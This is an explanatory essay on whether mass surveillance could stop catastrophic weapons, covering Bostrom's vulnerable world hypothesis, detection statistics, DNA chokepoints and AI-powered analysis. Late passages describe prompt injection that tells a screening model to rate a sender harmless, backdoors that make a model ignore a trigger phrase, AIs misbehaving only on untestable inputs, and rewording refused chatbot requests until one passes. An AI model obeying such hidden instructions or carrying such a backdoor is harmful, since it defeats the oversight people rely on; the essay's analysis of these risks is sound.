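| 6 | about 200 | about 40 kW |

After four years the project would use about as much power as two or three large supermarkets, and after six, about as much as thirty American homes. Neither load would stand out on a thermal image or an electricity grid. If the halving time were fourteen months, at the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the power needed would take six years instead of four to fall to about 0.6 megawatts.

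The figures are for a model of fixed ability, while the best models would presumably still need enormous sites. A secret project on this scale would therefore be years behind the leaders, but that would not make it less threatening if the older model was already dangerous. Inspectors could track the chips instead, since a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. But sales records work best for large orders of new chips, and by then thousands of buyers would already own enough old ones.

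## Proposals to monitor everyone to stop catastrophic weapons

If a dangerous technology became small and cheap, looking for large sites would achieve little, and governments might want to watch everyone who could use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a civilisation would need to survive such a technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm, and they cannot put any back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

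Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long, since scientists elsewhere would have found it too, and no government could have removed all the glass and batteries from the world. Extortionists, fanatics and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

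### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

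Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The danger he calls a Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilisation with it. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the result is one bulky bomb equal to a few thousand tons of TNT, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the result is a germ that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. (His other types include states with strong reasons to strike first and millions of people who each do a little damage. Watching individuals helps less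 with those.)

He considers several ways out. Stopping research everywhere is unrealistic, and nobody knows how to change human motives so thoroughly that no one wants destruction. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves him with a general defence that combines preventive policing, reliable enough to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts, with a global authority able to make every state carry it out.

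### The freedom tag

To show how such policing might work, Bostrom imagines a world where everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and sends what they record to a computer centre, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the live feed. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show more, and can send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, such as most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

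The tag would record much of what plotters can hide from existing surveillance. Encryption would not protect their messages, because the camera would capture the screen and the fingers typing. Three friends who plan a bombing in one kitchen and almost never phone each other would each be wearing a microphone.

Bostrom says that if the system's cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of the system's cost. For 8 billion people, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, or 1.6 cents to record, send, store and interpret each hour of a person's life. Bostrom thinks that at that price the system might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

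Bostrom says he will discuss "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they are already well known. He lists several of them later but does not weigh them against the benefits. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Some critics have nevertheless read the article as a plan. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, has his own objections to Bostrom but calls this a misunderstanding, since the measures Bostrom suggests grow with the size of the threat.

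### How many plotters the system could miss

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nothing can deter. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them tries once to use the weapon, the system has to stop more than 99.9875 per cent of the attempts to keep the expected number of successes below one. The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

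| Share of plotters stopped | Expected successes | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | practically zero |
| 99% | 80 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

The share of plotters a surveillance system must stop depends on how many people each attack could kill. If each successful attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 of them to kill 15 per cent of humanity. A system that stopped 86 per cent of plotters would keep deaths just below that threshold, although the world economy would probably collapse much sooner. If a single attack could kill billions, a system that stopped 99.99 per cent of plotters would still be more likely than not to let at least one attack succeed.

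No known method comes close to the second standard. By Kaplan's figures, Israel's security services stopped about 78 per cent of planned suicide bombings between 2000 and 2007. The hypothetical computer search of 330 million people, with 99 per cent sensitivity, would miss 80 of the 8,000. If the four steps from collecting data to acting on it were equally reliable, each could fail only about once in 32,000 cases to meet the standard.

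The system would also have to cover nearly everyone. A million people without tags would include, on average, one plotter, so one country the size of Estonia could use up the whole margin by refusing to take part. This is why Bostrom pairs preventive policing with global governance. He writes that if a germ could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse, even if its constitution protects privacy. Under the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to impose the system on everyone else in an emergency.

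### Why false alarms matter less here

Monitoring everyone for a rare threat would produce mostly false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, the average person would be flagged about once every three years, and a world of 8 billion people would generate 8 million false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 667,000 hours a day, or 83,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Allowing for weekends, the world would need about 117,000 officers, far fewer than the police it already employs.

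If each alarm instead took two weeks to check, like the terrorism leads in earlier examples, 80 million officers would have to be on duty every day, one for every hundred people alive. The tag shortens the check because an officer can see what the wearer is doing and ask about it.

Quick reviews lead to misses, however. If each of the 8,000 plotters set off one alarm in a year, only one alarm in 365,000 would be real. An officer who reviewed 96 alarms a day would see a real one about once in 17 years, and by then might well dismiss anything that did not look like a bomb. If officers wrongly dismissed one real plotter in twenty, 400 plotters would get through, no matter how good the software was.

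Bostrom suggests in a footnote sending an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten think it deserves a closer look. Everybody on Earth would have to watch a five-minute clip about once every ten days. If each viewer had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a real threat and their judgments were independent, fewer than one real case in a million would fall short of ten votes. But their judgments would not be independent, because preparations that looked like home brewing would mislead nearly all of them.

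Since each check takes little time, the operators could flag far more people. Flagging one person in 100 each day would still occupy only about 830,000 officers. The remaining misses would be threats that neither the computer nor the people reviewing the recording recognise.

### What the cameras would have to recognise

According to Bostrom, whether a state could intercept a plotter in time depends on how long the preparations take, how easy they are to observe, and whether anyone can tell them apart from behaviour that society does not want to forbid.

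Longer preparation makes a plot much easier to detect. The table assumes that each day of preparation gives the surveillance system a separate chance of recognising the plot, and shows the daily chance needed to stop 99.9875 per cent of plotters.

| Length of preparation | Daily chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| One day | 99.99% |
| One week | 72% |
| One month | 26% |
| One year | 2.4% |

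A fairly poor detector might be enough to catch a five-person team that works for a year, especially since each member wears a tag. Catching somebody who can finish in an afternoon would require an almost perfect detector and police who arrive within hours. The table overstates the system's chance of detection, because work that looks innocent one day will probably look innocent the next.

Bostrom also considers building a worldwide surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because a threat could appear too quickly for a government to build one in response. In his example, a laboratory publishes a harmless-looking result, and days later a blogger explains how to kill millions with it.

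A wearable surveillance tag records only what happens in front of it. It would show someone assembling a device, but not what is in a clear liquid or why the wearer wants it. If an automated laboratory did the work, the tag might record only the wearer typing an order.

Telling plots from innocent acts is the hardest of the three conditions. People handle glass, metal and batteries whenever they repair a torch, so in the "easy nukes" world, seeing someone handle them would be almost no evidence of a plot (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Microbiologists who study a disease use many of the same techniques as someone who wants to spread it. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001, he prepared the spores in the laboratory where he worked, and a tag would have recorded what looked like a scientist doing his job.

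A government can make such acts easier to interpret by banning them even when they are innocent. If owning glass and batteries requires a licence, anyone who has them without one is worth investigating. Bostrom expects something like this after the first few cities are destroyed, with police raids on homes, large rewards for informers and perhaps execution on the spot for possession. When the innocent activity is more common, the state has to ban more of ordinary life before its cameras become useful.

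He also thinks that the public would by then accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. The search of 330 million people flagged 333 innocent people for each plotter, which would fail even this standard. He mentions milder versions, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment, or giving tags only to people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Such a list would turn the scheme into targeted surveillance.

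### Whether enough people want mass destruction

Nobody has measured the apocalyptic residual, and Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess. Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, questions both his premises and the costs of surveillance, and concludes that monitoring everyone is not a good idea. She thinks few people want a global catastrophe. Those who use violence for a political goal may accept a compromise, and those who want destruction for its own sake are fewer and probably less capable. She adds that people who want a catastrophe also need the knowledge and means to cause one.

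Her first point would make the task easier. If one person in 100 million wanted mass destruction, there would be 80 such people, and the system would have to stop 98.75 per cent of them to keep the expected number of successes at one. If the rate were one in a billion, there would be eight, and the system would have to stop 87.5 per cent. Her point about means is a weaker objection to Bostrom, because in a Type-1 vulnerability the means are by definition easy to get. It works better as a reason to doubt that such a technology will appear.

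Bostrom argues that halving the number of would-be attackers would lower the risk of catastrophe only slightly, perhaps by 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastating civilisation might take thousands of attackers or just one. Suppose the number needed lies between one and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Halving the number of attackers moves it by less than a third of one step, which removes about 7 or 8 per cent of the risk. The same reasoning applies to surveillance, although Bostrom does not say so. A system that stopped half the plotters would reduce the risk by the same amount, and one that stopped 99 per cent would remove about half of it. On these assumptions an imperfect system has some value, but most of the benefit requires a level of reliability that nobody has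 reached.

Surveillance could also increase the number of people who want destruction. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which heavier policing drifts into totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so seems to justify still heavier policing. If the effect doubled the number of such people to 16,000, the system would have to stop 99.994 per cent of them to keep the expected toll the same. Even a small effect would matter because the system has so little room for error, though Ćirković's main illustration is fictional and a police state might prevent more attacks than it provokes.

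Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and steer research away from the dangerous ones. That would reduce the need to monitor everyone, but a good map would also show malicious people which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk in this way.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks many arguments about catastrophic risk depend on whether black balls exist. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as they are. Nielsen assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. He points out that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for a friendly world,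 because nature has tried combinations of matter at random, whereas someone who understands the physics can search for destructive ones.

Bostrom also notes that danger depends on more than the laws of nature. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and faster detection of outbreaks could therefore make the same weapon much less dangerous, and would also protect people from natural diseases. Bostrom supports developing such defences early but doubts they would be enough against every weapon, because some forms of attack may always be easier than defence.

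### Who would control the system

Bostrom accepts that a system able to stop every plotter could also stop every rebellion. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become more conventional, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. Leaving the system on standby would only partly reduce these dangers. He quotes a 2013 warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that cameras activated only by warrant might work properly for years and still prove "too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

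As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and showing officials only what they need for a decision. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. This is possible, but he admits that someone could subvert a well-meant system or copy it elsewhere without the safeguards.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a small example of how such restrictions come under pressure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, describes it in Yascha Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. The company's June 2024 contract restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, and the department expanded the contract in July 2025 with essentially the same restrictions. A few months later a new official, Emil Michael, decided that they were too onerous. After negotiations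 failed, the department dropped Anthropic and labelled it a supply chain risk. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Michael as objecting that one supplier wanted "to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". His objection was reasonable, since nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on the state. But the department had accepted those limits twice, and they came under attack within about eighteen months, whereas the safeguards on a worldwide system would have to last for decades.

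Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an easily used weapon of this kind appears this century, and that the system would prevent the resulting disaster half the time. It would then reduce the risk of devastation by 2.5 percentage points. If it also raised the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny by more than 2.5 points, and tyranny would be as bad as devastation, the world would be better off without it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the system would change either risk.

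### Watching the few places a plotter must use

A chokepoint is a service or material that anyone making a particular weapon has to use. Bostrom's example is DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genes to order. He suggests that governments could leave this work to a small number of closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. He also proposes stricter checks on customers and on staff in certain laboratories.

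Suppose 100,000 customers order DNA each year and ten of them intend to make a weapon. The base rate would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than one in a million. A check that wrongly flagged one customer in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a year. Four investigators could divide these among themselves and spend two weeks on each. An order for a gene from a deadly virus is also a far stronger clue than anything a camera is likely to record in a kitchen, because few customers need such a gene and those who do can usually prove where they work.

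Chokepoints fail differently from cameras because a plotter can choose a supplier that doesn't check orders. Checks at nine suppliers in ten therefore won't stop nine plotters in ten. Bostrom makes the same point about the rules for access to dangerous germs, which vary from country to country. He treats such controls as partial solutions because each protects against one kind of weapon, and perhaps only for a time.

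However, the freedom tag's software and officers would also have to know what to look for, so they could not recognise the steps of a recipe that nobody had described. Once the recipe was known, the tag would have an advantage over a new chokepoint, because its operators could update every device in a day, whereas the chokepoint might need new laws in every country.

Chatbots are one possible place to detect people seeking catastrophic weapons, since those without scientific training may ask them for help. AI companies already scan conversations for dangerous requests. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, objects that the companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He considers this machinery larger and more efficient than any other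 system of mass surveillance in history.

The comparison is hard to check, but the practice is mass surveillance in the usual sense. Marlinspike also has a commercial interest, because he runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations he says only the user can read.

One proposal is to monitor AI models instead of people. Companies would train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, then use them to check general models. This is meant to catch models with dangerous tendencies, but a person who wants a weapon may be using a model without them. A similar check could block dangerous answers without reporting who asked. A chemistry student refused by mistake would be annoyed, but would not risk the police visit that a mistaken report might bring.

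A user whose request is refused can reword it and try again, though. If a check blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting through. To prevent this, the service has to count each account's refusals and close the account after a few. Software could do this without anyone reading the conversations, even on a private service, but a user could reset the count by opening a new account.

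## Which limits superhuman analysis would remove

Suppose an AI could interpret data better and faster than the best human analysts, and a government could run as many copies as it liked. Whether a plot could still escape detection would depend on why searches fail now. Some fail because nobody has time to look, some because investigators have the clues but do not see what they mean, and others because the data do not contain the answer. An opponent can also defeat a search by anticipating it and changing their behaviour.

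| Limit | Example | What better analysis would do |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | The NSA translated the "zero hour" messages two days late | End it for desk work, though someone still has to visit the garage |
| Inference | Several people read the cable about al-Hazmi's flight and did nothing | Move it, up to a ceiling that the data set |
| Evidence | Three friends plan a bombing in a kitchen | Nothing, unless the analyst can collect new data |
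| Opponent | A plotter leaves his phone at home | Move it in either direction, since plotters can use AI too |

A good enough method could work out the key to ordinary encryption from what two phones exchange, although the AI attacks of 2026 came nowhere near doing so for the methods in use. No method could recover a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad from the intercepted text alone, because that text is consistent with every possible message of the same length.

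With superhuman analysis, labour would be the least important limit. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could make a political order permanent. It estimates that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, it would cost about $265 million to have software do two weeks' work (80 hours) on each of the 331,000 people flagged in the earlier example. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but a large state could afford even ten times that sum.

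### The best possible test

The table below imagines what a month of records might show about each resident. The numbers are invented.

| What the records show | Share of plotters | Share of innocent people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare purchases | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| One rare purchase | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |
| Unusual travel only | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| None of these | 40% | 89.79% | 0.45 |

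An agency that can tolerate only a certain number of false alarms should flag people in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until it reaches that number. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule finds more targets at the same false positive rate. Mao's university lecture notes, *Hypothesis Testing* (2022), include the proof. In the example, flagging everyone with two rare purchases catches 100 of the 1,000 plotters and also flags 33,000 innocent people. If the agency instead flagged people with one rare purchase until it reached 33,000 false alarms, it would catch only ten plotters.

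Even under the best rule, each person in the top row has a 0.3 per cent chance of being a plotter. Plotters and innocent people in that row have identical records, so a more intelligent analyst could not use those records to tell them apart. The same ceiling applies whenever no observation is more than 1,000 times likelier from a plotter than from an innocent person, because prior odds of 1 to 330,000 then give posterior odds of at most 1 to 330, however intelligent the analyst is.

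A second ceiling limits how far a test's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate. The gap can be no larger than the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of observations, between the shares of each group that fall into the set. Here the distance is about 50 percentage points, the sum of the differences in the first three rows. Mao shows that the larger of a test's two error rates, misses and false alarms, is at least half of one minus the distance. So every test on these records either misses at least a quarter of the plotters or flags at least a quarter of the innocent.

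For rare targets, the highest likelihood ratio matters more than the distance. The computer search had a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Those rates are almost 99 points apart, close to the maximum, yet the search still flagged 333 innocent people for each plotter. Conversely, if one plotter in ten owned something that no innocent person owns, the distance might be only ten points, but a search could find those plotters without any false alarms.

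Processing the records cannot raise either ceiling. By the data-processing inequality, nothing an analyst computes from the data, such as a score or a summary, can separate the two groups better than the data itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Binary hypothesis testing* uses this inequality to bound the error rates of every possible test. Processing can also lose information. A summary that included only "at least one rare purchase" would merge the top two rows, reducing the likelihood ratio for the best suspects from 1,000 to about 143.

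These theorems do not determine how high the ceiling is for real data, and optimists and sceptics about AI disagree mostly about that. Human analysts probably work far below the ceiling. The NSA reduced the false positive rate of its courier model more than twentyfold by training it on more suspects' phones, without collecting a new kind of data about anyone. A better analyst might notice, without any new data, that the order of the two rare purchases matters, and so split the top row into a large harmless group and a small group with a likelihood ratio of 100,000.

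### How long a search has to watch

More observations do raise the ceiling. If two days are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. The average daily gain from watching a plotter is the divergence

D = sum over all x of P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P(x) is the probability that a plotter's day produces the observation x, and Q(x) is the same probability for an innocent person. This is the relative entropy from the theory of hidden messages, with natural logarithms. Its unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

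By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if a search must find a fixed share of the plotters, its lowest achievable false positive rate falls roughly as e^(−nD) over n independent days, where D is the relative entropy of a plotter's daily data with respect to an innocent person's. An agency therefore needs about k/D days to reduce that rate to e^(−k). TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* pairs the lemma with Neyman and Pearson's result, which gives the form of the best test but not how quickly its errors shrink.

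The evidence must multiply the prior odds by 330,000 to bring them to even. The natural logarithm of 330,000 is 12.7, so this takes about 12.7/D days for a typical plotter. The table gives two cases in which the agency makes one yes-or-no observation a day.

| Daily divergence | A sign that would produce it | Half of plotters reach even odds after | Nine in ten reach them after |
|---|---|---|---|
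| 0.1 | Appears on 8% of plotters' days and 1% of innocent people's | about 127 days | about 250 days |
| 0.01 | Appears on 5% of plotters' days and 2.5% of innocent people's | about 1,270 days | about 2,200 days |

The last column is longer because some plotters happen to show the sign less often than average.

At a divergence of 0.1, an agency would have had time to find al-Hazmi, who lived in the United States for about twenty months before September 11. The search would be too slow to find the three friends who planned their bombing in two months, because sixty days of watching would raise the probability that each was a plotter to only about 0.1 per cent. At 0.01, the search would succeed only against people active for as long as Kaczynski, whose attacks spanned 17 years.

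A government could also act on weaker evidence. Bostrom mentions that a frightened state might take the extreme measure of locking up anybody whose chance of attempting to destroy a city exceeds 1 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent takes about 81 days at a divergence of 0.1, which shortens the wait by only a third. Among people exactly at that threshold, the state would imprison 99 innocent people for each plotter.

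The calculation also assumes that each day adds new evidence, but people repeat their routines. If Pollanen is right that a year of daily location records is worth about six independent observations, and each observation supplies 0.1 nats, a typical plotter would reach even odds after 21 years. Reaching even odds within one year would require more than two nats from each independent observation, enough to multiply the odds about eightfold. Combining different kinds of data would help more than recording the same kind more often.

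### People who look like plotters

The Chernoff–Stein lemma compares one kind of plotter with one kind of innocent person, but there are many kinds of each. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) extends the lemma to sets of possible behaviour. Under fairly general conditions, the rate at which errors shrink depends on the smallest divergence between any behaviour in one set and any in the other. If innocent people can change their habits from day to day, the comparison includes mixtures of innocent habits. A plotter whose data match such a mixture has a divergence of zero, so watching him for longer does not help distinguish him from innocent people.

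Lami's result is for a worst case, in which the test must protect even the innocent people who most resemble plotters. An agency willing to accuse some of those people can do better, but there is still a limit. If one innocent person in 1,000 lives exactly as the plotters do, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000, and the probability that a suspect is a plotter stays at or below 0.3 per cent however long the agency watches. That probability can reach 50 per cent only if no more than about 1,000 innocent people in the country live as the plotters do. The journalist at the top of the NSA's list of suspected couriers was one such innocent lookalike.

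Mimicry has its own limits, because a plotter still has to carry out the plot. If the plot requires something that innocent people hardly ever do, he leaves evidence on the day he does it. If it requires only ordinary acts, the strength of the evidence depends on how much those acts stand out. For example, a plot might require 20 extra instances of something innocent people do once every ten days on average.

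| Length of the plot | Times a plotter does it per 100 days (innocent people: 10) | Total evidence | Probability a typical plotter reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 30 | 13.0 nats | 56% |
| 200 days | 20 | 7.7 nats | 0.7% |
| 400 days | 15 | 4.3 nats | 0.02% |

Watching for longer does not help here, because the same acts are spread over more days. This is another form of the square-root law. The model leaves out some disadvantages of a long plot, such as more time for a member to leave or a relative to become worried. Many plots also need something rarer than an everyday act.

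Decoys make innocent people look like plotters. Suppose a pattern fits all 1,000 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, so each person who fits it has an even chance of being a plotter. If somebody arranges for another 9,000 innocent people to fit the pattern, the chance falls to one in eleven. A superhuman analyst might recognise many decoys, but AI also makes convincing ones easier to produce. Innocent uses of AI could have a similar effect. If millions of people let software place orders and write messages for them, their records may become more varied and contain more coincidences.

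### What the analyst can do about it

Neyman and Pearson's rule requires the analyst to know how often plotters and innocent people produce each observation. Agencies can measure innocent people by the million, but the NSA had only seven known couriers. If none of the seven had done a certain thing, up to about 35 per cent of all couriers might still do it, at 95 per cent confidence. Small errors also compound, so an analyst who overestimates each of ten likelihood ratios by half will overstate the combined ratio by a factor of about 58. That is as much evidence as 40 days of watching would supply at a divergence of 0.1.

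An AI that understood chemistry, engineering and logistics better than any person might work out what every version of a plot requires, including versions nobody has tried, and look for those requirements instead of resemblance to past plotters. A detective reasons this way when he infers, without needing past cases, that a man who wants to blow up a bridge must find out how it is built. This seems to be the most important way better inference could help with rare threats. GCHQ's 2010 search had a similar advantage, since the agency already knew from intelligence how al-Qaeda's operatives would communicate. But the AI's theories would get little testing, because plots are so rare.

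The ceilings also apply only to data that the analyst already holds. An investigator can get new evidence by asking a question, requesting a bank statement or visiting a garage. Publishing Kaczynski's essay led to his identification after the FBI's 82 million records had failed to, because the essay reached the one family that could recognize his writing.

An AI could investigate suspects closely on a scale that no police force could match. The odds that a person flagged by the computer search is a plotter are 1 to 333, so the investigator needs only another 5.8 nats of evidence to reach even odds. If close investigation yielded one nat a day, a typical plotter on the list would reach even odds in about six days. An AI could also choose the inquiry most likely to settle each suspect's case, whereas an overloaded office tends to send everyone the same form.

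Active investigation has two disadvantages that grow with its scale. Questions warn the guilty, as when an imam telephoned Zazi after agents had asked about him. They also intrude on the innocent, and an agency that followed up every name on the list would investigate 330,000 innocent people. If labour were cheap, the budget would no longer be a reason for restraint, and only the law would protect them. Evidence that exists only in somebody's head or behind a locked door would also remain out of reach until a person or a machine went to collect it. Superhuman analysis would therefore achieve much of its effect against hidden plots by making more collection worthwhile.

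### Whether a state could watch everybody

Finnveden and his co-authors consider the extreme case of such collection. They start from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power and AI systems that reliably share its goals. Today a ruler has to depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey. If AI did everything the institution needed to survive, including commanding the army, nobody could threaten it by refusing to work, and opponents would have to act against it. The institution could then assign one AI to watch each person constantly, which would be at least as effective as a loyal human watcher. They conclude that the institution could feasibly keep power for millions of years, but do not claim that this is likely. They also think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

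At $10 an hour, one watcher around the clock for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world produces. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 600 to reach the $140 per person per year that Bostrom imagined for the freedom tag. *AGI and Lock-in* cites estimates that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, the fall would take about 11 to 36 years from 2022. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that AGI will speed it up and make the world richer.

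The argument is fairly convincing about rebellions, because a serious attempt to bring down the institution would need many suspicious actions. If a watcher had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, a plan with fifty steps would still have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of going unnoticed. A plan with three steps, which is closer to what a lone attacker with an easily made weapon needs, would go unnoticed 73 per cent of the time. The institution can survive an attack it misses because it keeps copies of everything it needs all over the world, but those copies don't protect the attacker's victims. So a state could become almost impossible to overthrow while remaining unable to prevent every murder or bombing.

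Much of the conclusion also comes from the starting assumptions. A loyal watcher in every room would observe the kitchen conversation. This removes a limit of evidence by adding sensors, as the freedom tag does, and would partly work even with ordinary analysts. The authors also assume that the institution is overwhelmingly stronger than its opponent. They acknowledge that a watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, and suggest that the institution might have to forbid any AI better than its own.

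*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI could help states become despotic through surveillance and control, but could also weaken them relative to private groups that have their own AGI. The second outcome would also make surveillance less effective, because groups that left most of the work to software could plot with fewer members.

If an institution let its AI command the army, no officer could dismiss a correct warning the way a colonel did before the Hamas attack, but nobody could stop the AI from acting on a false alarm either.

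### When the analyst is wrong or deceived

The theorems assume an analyst who calculates perfectly, but a real analyst's mistakes also limit how much its reports can prove. Suppose an AI misreads one in 10,000 innocent people's files as conclusive proof of a plot. Its report of such proof then has a likelihood ratio of at most 10,000, however strong the evidence is in genuine cases, and the person it names has about a 3 per cent chance of being a plotter.

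Plotters can also attack the analyst directly. Language models process instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a plotter can hide an instruction in a message, such as telling the model screening it to rate the sender as harmless. Researchers have repeatedly fooled models this way. Human analysts can be fooled too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them.

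Someone who helps build the system could do more damage by training it to ignore anyone who uses a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, since nobody would happen to include the phrase. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a related problem, an AI that behaves badly only when given an input that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. They suggest extra supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, tools for inspecting the AI's internal calculations, and majority votes among many AIs with slightly different backgrounds. Voting removes random errors but not errors that all the voters share. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a determined institution could make its AI transparent enough to check, but they say much about this is uncertain.

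Testing is particularly hard when real targets are rare. An agency could pay people to act out plots and count how many the system missed. If the system missed none of 1,000, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 0.3 per cent for plots like those. Letting through fewer than one of Bostrom's 8,000 potential attackers requires a miss rate below 0.0125 per cent. Confirming that would take about 24,000 rehearsals without a single miss, and the actors would have to think of everything real plotters might do.
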